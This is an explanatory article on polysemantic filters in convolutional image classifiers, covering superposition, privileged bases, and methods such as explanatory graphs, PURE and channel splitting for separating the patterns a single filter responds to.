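Zhou and colleagues tested whether a classifier can work with mixed responses. They took an AlexNet trained on scenes, froze everything up to pool5, and replaced the pool5 responses with random mixtures of them. Then they retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with mixing, 51.9% when they retrained without mixing, and 50.3% in the original network. Classifying scenes therefore doesn't require one concept per filter. But the researchers mixed the responses artificially, so the experiment shows only that mixing needn't reduce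 accuracy, not why ordinary training would produce it.

### One concept with several looks

A conv5 filter in AlexNet adds up 1,728 weighted inputs, and very different inputs can give the same sum. This helps classification because the same object can look different as its pose and lighting change. If some lower filters respond to dogs' heads facing left and others to heads facing right, a higher filter with positive weights for both responds to a head in either pose. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and its examples, as summarised in Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, include detectors for dogs' heads in any pose.

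Filters that respond to patterns that look different are often called multifaceted, after *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) by Nguyen and colleagues. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025), a paper on combining trained networks, describes the neurons in that work as polysemantic because each responds to several input patterns. This wording blurs the distinction between responding to several concepts and responding to several views of one concept. If a filter responds to dogs' heads seen from the left and from the right, every response marks a dog's head, so the filter satisfies the full-range claim that all its responses share one concept. It is also a better head detector than a filter that misses half of the poses.

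Intermediate images can help tell the two cases apart. As a dog turns its head from left to right, a multifaceted head filter should keep responding, or at least respond again on the other side, and every image it responds to along the way shows a head. No such series of natural photographs connects a horse's head to a car wheel. The test isn't decisive, because some single concepts also have appearances with no intermediate images, such as the inside and the outside of a shop.

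Some filters fall between the two cases. In GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues found one filter that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They call these "concept generalizations". The first may detect four-legged animals, and the second probably responds to a shape and a colour.

Tolerance for different looks can also produce true mixtures, since a filter that accepts many variants of a head may accept other objects built from similar lower-level patterns. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence for this when they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 117 conv5 filters that changed their label, 96 kept a similar look (47 in shape, 31 in texture and 18 in colour). Another 13 moved to a similar type of object, and eight showed no clear similarity. This suggests that a filter's weights often describe a look that several objects share, although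 it is easy to find some resemblance between two sets of images after the fact.

### More patterns than filters

*Net2Vec* argues against one concept per filter on the grounds that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters, while Network Dissection's image collection has 1,197 concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to make the same point, that if there are many more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

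However, the argument holds only if the layer represents all of these concepts. Its filters could instead represent only the 256 most useful patterns.

An experiment with wider layers suggests that the number of filters limits the number of concepts. Zhou and colleagues replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with an average over each map and tripled conv5 to 768 filters. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but many more concepts had a detector. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 filters, added few new ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that only a limited number of distinct concepts help classify scenes. More filters also mean more chances for one to match a label, so the increase up to 768 doesn't prove that previously mixed filters had split up.

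### Two filters for three patterns

Superposition is a way to represent more patterns than there are filters. The responses of all the filters at one position form a vector, and each pattern corresponds to a direction. For example, two filters, A and B, can represent three patterns. A head produces the responses (1, 0), a wheel produces (0, 1), and a leg produces (0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 approximates 1/√2, the value that gives all three directions length 1.

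Filter A responds to heads and legs, and filter B responds to wheels and legs, so neither detects just one pattern. The next layer can still test for each pattern by taking a readout along that pattern's direction, which means multiplying the two filters' responses by the pattern's coordinates and adding the products. For a leg, the readout is 0.71·A + 0.71·B.

| Pattern at the position | A | B | Head readout | Wheel readout | Leg readout |
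|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Leg | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Head and wheel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The leg readout gives 0.71 for a head because the head and leg directions overlap, which is called interference. A threshold of 0.85 removes this interference, so a pattern shown alone triggers only its own readout.

The code fails in the last row, where a head and a wheel together give a leg readout of 1.41, more than a real leg does. If patterns vary in strength, no other readout can fix this, because a leg 1.41 times as strong produces the same responses, (1, 1).

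This matters more when the patterns occur together more often. If each pattern occurs independently at 1% of positions, there is about one false leg for every 100 real ones, compared with one for every four if each occurs at half of all positions.

A head and a wheel at different positions don't interfere within the feature maps, because each position has its own pair of responses. They can interfere later if the network averages each map before classifying, as networks used for class activation mapping do. A horse in front of a cart can then produce the same averages as a few legs.

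Two filters leave little room, so the overlap in this example is large. With 256 filters, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 1/√256, or 0.06. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. (Work on superposition speaks of "neurons", which in a convolutional layer correspond to filters, and of "features", which are the patterns they represent.)

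The threshold matters as much as the directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, compares readouts for two features in a single dimension. A linear readout, which has no threshold, leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained. A readout with a ReLU recovers almost all of it when the features are rare. If a head moves the response up and a wheel moves it down, one ReLU can keep the positive values for the head and another can keep the negative values for the wheel.

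### When training produces superposition

The example shows that a network could share filters in this way. To find out whether training leads to it, Elhage and colleagues built small networks with artificial features, so they knew exactly what there was to represent. A network received a list *x* of feature values, compressed it into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, and restored it as

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

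Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with a higher weight for more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

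Without the final ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this with two costs. If *Wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *Iᵢ* its importance, the loss of the linear network behaves like

Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ*(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. With two equally important features and one dimension, storing only one feature gives a total loss of 1, because the other is missing. Storing both in opposite directions, as 1 and −1, makes the first sum 0 but the second 2, so the linear network has a lower loss when it drops one.

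If a network stores two features in opposite directions and only one is present, its interference with the other is negative, and a ReLU sets it to zero, so storing both causes no error. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the network can't recover either. Sharing a dimension this way therefore helps only when the features rarely occur together.

These networks have no ReLU between the compression and the readout, so their neurons don't behave like filters. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU there too, using five neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. When features were present at least half of the time, each neuron responded to one feature. When they were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. When they were present 4% of the time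 or less, two neurons responded to each feature.

The code for three features in two neurons is almost the same as the one for heads, wheels and legs. The weights of one feature point in the direction (1, 1), and those of the other two point in opposite directions at right angles to it, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the responses are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). But when a head and a wheel appear together, their weights cancel before the ReLU, so this network misses both instead of detecting a leg.

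### Pure peaks and mixed weaker responses

In another of these experiments, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were moderately rare, the neurons for the most important features tended to be pure, and a few heavily mixed neurons represented the less important ones. According to *Decom-Renorm-Merge*, Scherlis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how networks divide limited capacity.

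Many of the neurons had one feature with a large weight and one or more with small weights. Elhage and colleagues note that such a neuron's strongest responses would nearly all come from the main feature, while its weaker responses would be much more mixed. This is one way a horse filter could have high peaks on heads and lower ones on necks.

They also found a mechanism that makes unequal weights useful. Suppose a neuron responds to a head with weight 2 and to a neck with weight ½, and the readouts multiply its response by ½ for the head and by 2 for the neck. A neck of strength 1 produces a response of ½, which gives a correct neck readout of 1 and a false head readout of 0.25. A head of strength 1 produces a response of 2, which gives a correct head readout of 1 but a false neck readout of 4. In the trained network, a second neuron suppressed the large false readout.

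Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance to real networks "only suggestive". They chose the features and set how rare and important each one was, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a trained classifier.

### Cats and cars in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues described the best-known mixed neuron in an image classifier, which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. It may respond to both faces and legs because both are evidence for a cat, just as a head and neck are both evidence for a horse, but this doesn't explain its response to the fronts of cars.

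AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. It reports that, as far as anyone can tell, the two share no underlying feature that would explain the response, and that the neuron just happened to acquire unrelated features. This judgement is based largely on images that activate the neuron, so it can't completely exclude a shared property that people don't recognise.

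Visualization can also hide the fact that a filter mixes patterns. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods that follow the gradient to an image with a high response tend to show only one of the filter's patterns. For example, someone who saw only a picture of a cat's face for this neuron would have taken it for a face detector.

Superposition could explain why some neurons respond to both cats and cars. A cat's face and the front of a car rarely appear at the same position, so a network that uses the same neurons for both will rarely confuse them. *Zoom In* also describes neurons that represent both cars and dogs, which are similarly unlikely to appear in the same place.

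Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, could also explain why mixing increases with depth. Elhage and colleagues report that a larger share of neurons in InceptionV1's later layers are polysemantic. They suggest that this is because higher-level features are rarer. An edge occurs at many positions in almost any photograph, while a dog's floppy ear occurs at few positions in few photographs. In their small networks, features shared neurons more when they were rarer. But later layers also combine more lower-level patterns and see more of the image, so the other causes could explain the trend too.

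### Mixing without a shortage

A filter can respond to several patterns even when the network has as many filters as patterns. Suppose a network has two filters and two patterns, with directions (0.71, 0.71) for heads and (0.71, −0.71) for wheels. The directions are perpendicular, so the patterns don't interfere, but both filters respond to both patterns, one of them with opposite signs. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features instead of by what individual neurons respond to. They require that the directions overlap and that a readout can still recover each feature, so a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition.

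Filters can also come to mix patterns by chance. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reviews theory and experiments in which random starting weights, regularization (a penalty that favours simpler solutions) and noise happened to align several features with one neuron early in training. Further training reinforced the overlap, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found mixed neurons in a small trained network, even though it had fewer features than neurons. The paper's explanation is that there are many more ways to assign features to overlapping sets of neurons than to separate sets, so training is more likely to end at an overlapping one. For example, two features can each use two of four neurons in 36 ways. They share one neuron in 24 of these, both neurons in six, and none in the other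 six.

It is not yet known how many of a real classifier's mixed filters come from a shortage of filters and how many from such accidents. Adding filters should help with a shortage but may do little about accidents. The gain from widening AlexNet's conv5 is consistent with a shortage. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that people could predict the responses of filters in larger networks no better than those in smaller ones, which is hard to explain if a shortage is the only cause.

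### Are single filters special?

If filters mix patterns, a random mixture of filters might be as good a unit of analysis as a single filter. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that there was "no distinction" between the two. They compared the images that produced the highest response in a single unit with those that had the highest value along a random direction in the same layer. The two sets looked equally coherent, both for a network that recognised handwritten digits and for AlexNet.

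Bau and colleagues found evidence that individual filters match concepts more often than random mixtures of filters do. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 responses of conv5 at every position, the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. A rotation preserves all distances and loses no information, so a later layer could undo it exactly. If concepts occurred in most directions, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original. Instead, the number declined as they gradually increased the rotation from zero. The longer study by Zhou and colleagues also found a clear drop in networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, with ten repetitions for each.

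The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the response range. Suppose filter A responds only to heads and filter B only to wheels, both with strengths from 0 to 10, and the two objects never coincide. In the mixture 0.8·A + 0.6·B, the strongest head reaches 8 and the strongest wheel reaches 6. All responses above 6 come from heads, so the top images look coherent. Responses below 6 come from both heads and wheels. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, and they acknowledged that such images don't explain a unit's behaviour on other inputs. Bau and colleagues compared the strongest 0.5% of responses with labels across a whole image collection.

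Zhou and colleagues show a real case of this, in which one direction in the rotated layer seemed to detect heads. Its top image patches were highly consistent, but its overlap with labelled heads across the whole collection was lower than the best single filter's. Unlike A in the example, a single filter rarely dominates a random direction among 256 filters. The direction's top images may still look alike because similar photographs activate the same filters.

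Filters are probably special because the ReLU acts on each one separately. In the small networks without a ReLU on the compressed list, rotating *W* by any amount gives exactly the same outputs, so no direction has a special role. When Elhage and colleagues added the ReLU, features lined up with neurons. They call a set of directions that has a special role a privileged basis.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the activation function, usually a ReLU in CNNs, causes responses to align with individual neurons. It replaced the usual activation functions with ones that treat a different set of directions differently from the rest. After training, the responses clustered around those directions instead of around individual neurons. This is stronger evidence than the rotation test that the activation function causes the alignment, because the experiment changes the supposed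 cause before training and measures the effect.

Batch normalization substantially reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate a layer's directions away from the filters more easily, but they didn't test this separately.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) defines a privileged axis as one that carries more information about a target than a random direction does, whether or not it encodes a single feature. It suggests that vision networks may lie at the strongly privileged end of a range, with language models closer to mixed responses. A filter that responds to both cats' faces and car fronts can therefore carry much more information about either one than a random mixture of filters does.

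## Separating several patterns within one filter

A filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse usually produces a separate peak for each, so its feature map may still distinguish them. But horses' positions and poses vary between photographs, so the head's peak appears at different units. A method can identify that peak by its position relative to other peaks, or by tracing which filters in the layer below produced it.

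### A part from three annotations

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, used position. They represent a part, such as a sheep's head, with an And-Or graph. This is a tree in which OR nodes stand for a choice between alternatives and AND nodes for a combination of components. It has four layers:

1. The semantic part is an OR node whose alternatives are several templates.
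2. A part template is an AND node for one look of the part, such as a black sheep's head seen from the front. It combines many latent patterns.
3. A latent pattern is an OR node for a piece of the part, such as a corner of the nose, or for something near it, such as the neck. Its alternatives are units.
4. The units of the CNN are the leaves of the tree.

Each latent pattern belongs to one filter and to a square area of that filter's map. The square covers about 75×75 pixels of the photograph. In a new photograph, the method picks the unit in this square with the highest score. A unit's score rises with its response and falls with its squared distance from the centre of the square. It also falls if the unit is out of place relative to the 15 nearest latent patterns in the layer above. The method can therefore pick a well-placed unit over one with a stronger response.

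Each chosen unit then gives an estimate of where the part is. If *p* is the unit's position and Δ the usual offset from this latent pattern to the centre of the part, the estimate is *p* + Δ. For a candidate centre *c*, every latent pattern adds a penalty of

5 · min(‖*p* + Δ − *c*‖², 37²)

with distances in pixels. An estimate that is 200 pixels off costs no more than one that is 37 pixels off, so a few patterns on the wrong peak hardly move the result. The method calculates the best total for each template and takes the template with the highest.

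One filter can supply a latent pattern for the head in one square of its map and another for the neck in a different square. The method therefore needs the responses within each square to come mostly from the same thing, but it doesn't need all of a filter's responses to share one concept. Because the squares stay in the same place in every photograph, the animals have to be in roughly the same place too, so Zhang and colleagues crop each photograph to the animal and resize it.

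Building a graph requires a person to draw a box around the part in as few as three photographs, one for each template. The method then ranks every possible latent pattern in the last nine convolutional layers of a VGG-16. A high-ranking pattern responds strongly near the centre of its square and predicts the annotated box well. It must also respond in a stable place in the many photographs without annotations, which keeps the graph from describing only the annotated heads. The average template has about 4,576 latent patterns, each with about 136 candidate units.

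Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs on six kinds of animal from the PASCAL VOC collection. With three annotations, the predicted centre of the head fell inside the annotated box in 73.0% of photographs. The best competing method, an older detector known as a deformable part model, reached 35.3%. Twelve annotations raised the graph's result only to 75.1%, but raised that of Fast R-CNN, a neural object detector, from 32.7% to 54.5%.

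A stricter test requires the predicted box to have an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real one. The graph scored 29.2% with three annotations and 34.6% with twelve, compared with 15.5% and 31.3% for Fast R-CNN. The graph is at a disadvantage because it gives every head with the same template a box of the same size. But its small lead with twelve annotations suggests that its main strength is learning from very few examples.

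*Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering* is another version by the same group that learns from a person's answers to questions. Like the first version, it extracts units only for parts that someone has requested.

### Responses as points

Zhang and colleagues use an explanatory graph to try to separate the patterns in each filter without part annotations. The method still needs a box around each animal, because they again crop the photographs and train the network to distinguish one category from background images. They then learn one graph for that category.

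Each node of the graph is a part pattern that belongs to one filter. For VGG-16, the graph has four layers, which correspond to the network's ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth convolutional layers. Zhang and colleagues give each filter 40 patterns in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two. With 512 filters in each layer, the total is 512 · (40 + 40 + 20 + 20) = 61,440 patterns.

The method treats a feature map as a cloud of points. A unit with a response of 3 counts as three "activation entities" at that unit's position, and a unit with a negative response counts as none. A mixture model then describes where the points come from. It assumes that each point was produced either by one of the filter's *N* patterns or by noise. If *V* stands for a pattern, the probability of a point at position *p* is

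P(*p*) = 1/(*N* + 1) · [Σ_V P(*p* | *V*) + τ]

up to a constant factor that cancels out. The term P(*p* | *V*) is a bell curve around the place where the model expects the pattern. The noise level τ is 0.1 everywhere, so noise can explain a point at any position, but only moderately well. Learning adjusts the patterns until they make the points in all the photographs as probable as possible.

The noise component accounts for peaks that fit none of the patterns, such as responses to leaves and fences behind the animal. Without it, the patterns would have to account for these peaks too.

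### Two patterns and three peaks

A one-dimensional example shows how the model divides up a map. Suppose a filter has two patterns, expected at positions 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. In one photograph, its map has peaks at 2.5, 6.4 and 11. The two patterns and the noise each have a prior probability of one third. Because the priors are equal, they cancel out, so the probability that each one produced a peak is its density at that position divided by the sum of the three densities.

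| Peak | Density from pattern at 2 | Density from pattern at 6 | Noise | Probability of pattern at 2 | Probability of pattern at 6 | Probability of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.352 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 78% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 6.4 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.1 | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The model assigns the first two peaks to different patterns and the third to noise. With these settings, noise is the more likely explanation for any peak more than about 1.7 units from the nearest pattern.

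The heights of the peaks don't affect these probabilities, but the method uses them to locate a pattern in a photograph. It picks the unit with the largest product of response and density. Suppose the three peaks have heights of 3, 2 and 8. For the pattern at 6, the peak at 6.4 scores 2 · 0.368 = 0.74, and the peak at 11 scores almost nothing although it is four times as high. A method that used only the highest peak of the map, as the baselines for whole filters do, would mark position 11 and miss both parts.

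Nothing in this one photograph marks the peak at 11 as noise. If a pattern had started at 10, the model would have assigned that peak to it. The model can learn that a peak is noise only from other photographs, in which nothing appears at the corresponding place.

### Learning from the top layer down

Fixed positions like 2 and 6 wouldn't work well for animals in different poses. Below the top layer, the explanatory graph therefore predicts each pattern's position from patterns in the layer above, which the method has already located in the photograph.

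Let μ_V be the usual position of a pattern *V*, and μ_V′ that of a pattern *V′* in the layer above. If the method has found *V′* at *p*_V′, it expects *V* at

*p*_V′ + μ_V − μ_V′

so only the offset between the two patterns matters. Each pattern has 15 such connections. The model multiplies the 15 bell curves and takes the fifteenth root, which gives a bell curve around the average of the 15 predictions if they all have the same spread.

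Suppose the horse stands further to the right, and each connected pattern is shifted right by 3. The model now predicts the two patterns at 5 and 9. A peak at 6.4, which belonged to the second pattern before, now belongs to the first with a probability of 57% and to the second with a probability of 5%. The same unit can therefore represent different parts in different photographs.

Expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting mixtures, alternates between computing these probabilities and improving the patterns. If the peaks in the example are equally high, a full update would move the two centres to the weighted averages of the peaks, 2.50 and 6.39. Zhang and colleagues take a step in that direction, using all the photographs together. They then reselect each pattern's 15 connections to fit the responses better, and repeat the procedure 20 times for each layer, starting with the top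 one.

The connections also help distinguish parts from noise. Zhang and colleagues assume that if a peak lies on a real part, other filters respond to neighbouring parts at steady offsets. Simon and Rodner used the same idea to choose among whole filters, while the explanatory graph applies it to all of a filter's peaks, including low ones.

The top layer has no layer above it, so its patterns have fixed expected positions in the cropped photograph. All the other layers depend on these positions, directly or indirectly. If the crop were loose or the animal took up a very different part of it, the errors would begin at the top and spread downwards.

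The model separates patterns only by position. If a filter responds to a horse's eye in some photographs and to its ear in others, the two places may be close enough for a single pattern to cover both. But the same part may produce two patterns if it appears in different places when horses face left and right. Limiting a graph to one category also keeps some mixtures out of it. A graph for cats doesn't cover the fronts of cars, so it can't show whether a filter responds to them as well.

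Zhang and colleagues begin by asking how many patterns each filter encodes, but their method can't determine this because they set the number by hand. A filter that responds only to heads still gets 20 or 40 patterns, so the extra ones must represent smaller areas of the head or something else.

### How stable the patterns are

If a pattern always marks the same part of a bird, its distance from the bird's head should stay about the same in every photograph. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a measure called location instability. They calculated the distances from a pattern's position to the annotated head, back and tail, divided by the diagonal of the image. The measure is the standard deviation of each distance over the photographs, averaged over the three landmarks. They compared the graph's patterns with whole filters, each represented by its highest peak:

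| Network | Whole filters | Explanatory graph | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

The last network is part of an image generator, so the improvement isn't limited to classifiers. Part detector discovery, which selects whole filters by their distance from annotated parts, had an instability of 0.2291. An older method that collects informative image patches without a CNN had an instability of 0.1341.

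These results are consistent with the idea that a filter's highest peak jumps between parts and that the graph separates those parts. But the test favors the graph, because the graph selects patterns for stable positions, which is also what the test measures. A pattern that always marked the same point of the crop, regardless of the photograph, would also be fairly stable, since cropped birds have their heads and tails in similar places. The comparison doesn't include such a baseline. Another useful control would be a graph learned from an untrained network. If its patterns were nearly as stable, the positional model would explain most of the improvement.

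The selection of patterns and photographs also favours the graph. For each method, Zhang and colleagues used the 500 highest-scoring patterns and the 20 highest-scoring photographs for each pattern. The graph's score includes how well a unit fits the expected position, so the test uses photographs in which the fit is good, whereas a whole filter is scored only by its response. The selection is also stricter for the graph, because 500 patterns are less than 1% of a VGG-16 graph, while 500 filters are about a quarter of the 2,048 filters in the same four layers.

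Part detector discovery did worse than filters that nobody had selected for any part, which is odd. It uses gradients instead of the highest peak to locate a filter, and this may explain some of the difference. However, Zhang and colleagues ran all the comparison methods themselves, and this result is a reason for caution about how well those methods were working.

### What people saw

A test with human raters avoids some of the circularity, because raters judge what a pattern marks, not how stable its position is. Zhang and colleagues showed raters each pattern's highest-scoring image regions, enough to make up about 30% of the pattern's total score over all images. A pattern's purity is the share of these regions that the raters judged to show the same part of a bird.

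One baseline used all of a filter's responses, and the other used only its highest peak. Zhang and colleagues report that the graph's patterns represented parts much more clearly than the filters did. This is the most direct evidence that the graph separates patterns people recognise as parts.

The raters judged patterns from the second layer of the graph, where every VGG-16 filter has 40 patterns. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues averaged the purity over as many patterns as there are filters, but they chose the patterns with the highest total scores. They thus compared all the filters with only the top fortieth of the patterns. The ratings support the claim that the graph contains many pure patterns, but they give little evidence about whether all 40 patterns of a typical filter are pure. The ratings also don't cover the weaker responses outside the top 30%, although including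 those responses was one reason for building the graph.

In another demonstration, they kept only the units assigned to the highest-scoring 10% of patterns, set all others to zero, and reconstructed the photograph. The animals remained visible while most of the background disappeared. This suggests that the patterns lie mainly on the animal, but it doesn't test whether each pattern stays on the same part.

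### Locating heads

The patterns have no names, so using them to find heads still requires a few annotations. Zhang and colleagues put an And-Or graph on top of the explanatory graph and used the explanatory graph's nodes as the latent patterns. For each of three annotated heads, they chose the patterns that scored highest and lay near the annotation. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and real positions, as a fraction of the image diagonal. All the methods used the same three annotations.

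| Photographs | Explanatory graph | And-Or graph of 2017 | Linear classifier on image patches | Part detector discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200-2011 birds | 0.0862 | 0.0915 | 0.3120 | 0.2333 |
| Pascal VOC, 6 animals | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet, 30 animals | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 | 0.225 |

On the bird images, the explanatory graph's error is just over a third of that of part detector discovery. This comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage, because it was designed for thousands of annotated photographs. With full annotations, Simon and colleagues reported an error of 0.16 for the forehead, which Zhang and colleagues use as the bird's head. The graph's error is well below that too, although it also used a deeper network trained further on birds.

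The results for part detector discovery seem to depend a good deal on chance. In the 2017 paper, its error on birds' heads rose from 0.2333 to 0.3401 when the number of annotations increased from three to twelve, although more annotations should make it easier to pick a good filter. Replacing the network with a VGG-16 trained further on birds also raised the error, to 0.3269 with three annotations. With so few examples, one unlucky choice of filter can determine the whole result.

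The comparison between the two graphs has a similar problem. The 2018 papers list an error of 0.0915 on birds for the 2017 And-Or graph, but Zhang and colleagues originally reported 0.1115. That difference is larger than the explanatory graph's lead. It is safer to conclude that learning patterns without part annotations works about as well as learning them with annotations, which is still a considerable achievement.

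The graph also does worse than other methods on some animals, which the averages don't show. On the cows in Pascal VOC, its error is 0.258, compared with 0.220 for part detector discovery and 0.251 for the linear classifier. When success requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the graph has the best average over the six animals, 20.3% against 15.5% for the best version of Fast R-CNN. But it finds only 8.2% of cows' heads and 14.5% of sheep's heads, while Fast R-CNN finds 18.7% and 19.4%. On horses, the graph's 10.0% is below the linear classifier's 16.1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method locates only the centre of a part and doesn't estimate its size.

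Good results from the graph don't show that each pattern represents only one part. For birds, each template uses 10% of all the patterns, or about 6,100 in a VGG-16 graph. For Pascal VOC, Zhang and colleagues set the share to 40%, or about 24,600. With that many patterns, the result can be accurate even if a large minority of them are on the wrong part. The same was true of Xiao and colleagues' groups of filters.

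Zhang and colleagues call their graph a rough representation of what the network has learned and add that it is still difficult to separate textures from a filter. This fits how the method works, since fur or feathers cover large areas and don't produce a peak at a steady offset from anything.

### Splitting a filter by its inputs

A filter can respond equally strongly, and at the same position, to a cat's face and to the front of a car. The two responses probably have different causes, because different filters in the layer below detect whiskers and headlights. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use these causes to separate a filter's patterns. They assume that each pure feature has its own circuit, a part of the network that carries out one task, and that several circuits meet at a polysemantic filter.

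For each filter, they take the 100 images that excite it most. They then calculate how much every filter in the layer below contributed to the response. The contribution of lower filter *i* to filter *k* is

*Rᵢ* = *Aᵢ* · ∂*Aₖ*/∂*Aᵢ*

which is the lower filter's response multiplied by the rate at which the upper response changes with it. Each image thus gets a list of contributions. The method divides the 100 lists into two clusters with k-means and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. For a new image, it calculates the contributions again and assigns the response to the nearest cluster.

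Suppose a filter adds up the responses of lower filters for snouts, fur, lines and corners, each with a weight of 1, and gives a lower filter for sky a weight of 0.

| Photograph | Snout | Fur | Lines | Corners | Sky | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog outdoors | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Maze | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The response is 5 in each case, so it can't distinguish dogs from mazes. Comparing the lower responses directly also fails, because the sky puts the two dogs 6 units apart, while the indoor dog and the maze are only √26 ≈ 5.1 apart. The sky has a weight of zero, so the contributions exclude it and are identical for the two dogs.

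Dreyer and colleagues found a filter that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, and others that combine lipstick with boars, or printed letters with orcas. They also found a filter for vegetation on the horizon where irrelevant content affected an earlier method, which clusters the responses of the filter's own layer. The method overestimated the differences between the filter's images because some contained aeroplanes or boats.

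To measure the result, they cropped each image to the region that mattered to the filter and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In three ResNets, with two to five clusters, splitting by contributions made the crops more alike within clusters and more different between them than splitting by responses did. In ResNet-50, clustering the crops by appearance made a larger difference for a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 filters, which suggests that these filters are more polysemantic.

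CLIP can separate images that the network processes similarly, though. One filter seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP represents the crops of dogs and windmills differently, but the contributions show that the network arrives at the response in a similar way. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the network treats differently. Contributions could help with filters like Mu and Andreas's example, which responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes. If the same filters for vertical rails in lower layers produce all three responses, the filter probably encodes one concept that lacks a label.

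Different contributions from lower filters are weaker evidence of different concepts. Different lower filters can respond to different views of one thing, as with the filter for dogs' heads in any pose, and the method would then split a pure detector in two. K-means makes this more likely because it always returns the requested number of clusters, even for a pure filter. If two clusters are requested, it also returns only two for a filter with three patterns, and Dreyer and colleagues show filters where this happened.

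The method uses only the 100 images that activate each filter most strongly, and gives each image one list of contributions. It therefore applies the peak claim, that the strongest responses share a concept, to parts of filters instead of whole filters. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test the lower peaks.

The first step is to determine whether a filter needs splitting. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes an index that uses neurons' behavior to find those with entangled features in large trained networks. It treats separating circuits as a different line of work.

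### Splitting the network itself

PURE sorts a filter's responses but doesn't change the filter, so it produces no new filter to visualise or remove. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) changed the network so that it contains a separate filter for each pattern.

One method tests filters that matter to at least two classes. For each class, it averages the contributions the filter receives from the layer below, and it classifies the filter as polysemantic if the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. A filter that detects dogs and matters to several breeds should score above the threshold, because similar filters in the layer below activate it for each breed.

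To split a filter, they sort its incoming connections into those that matter mainly for the first class, those that matter mainly for the second, and those that aren't specific to either. One new filter gets the first and the shared connections, and the other gets the second and the shared ones. Since this counts the shared connections twice, a third filter contains only those, and the network subtracts its response. If the three groups contribute *a*, *b* and *s*, the result is

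(*a* + *s*) + (*b* + *s*) − *s* = *a* + *b* + *s*

which is the response of the original filter. The network's predictions stay the same.

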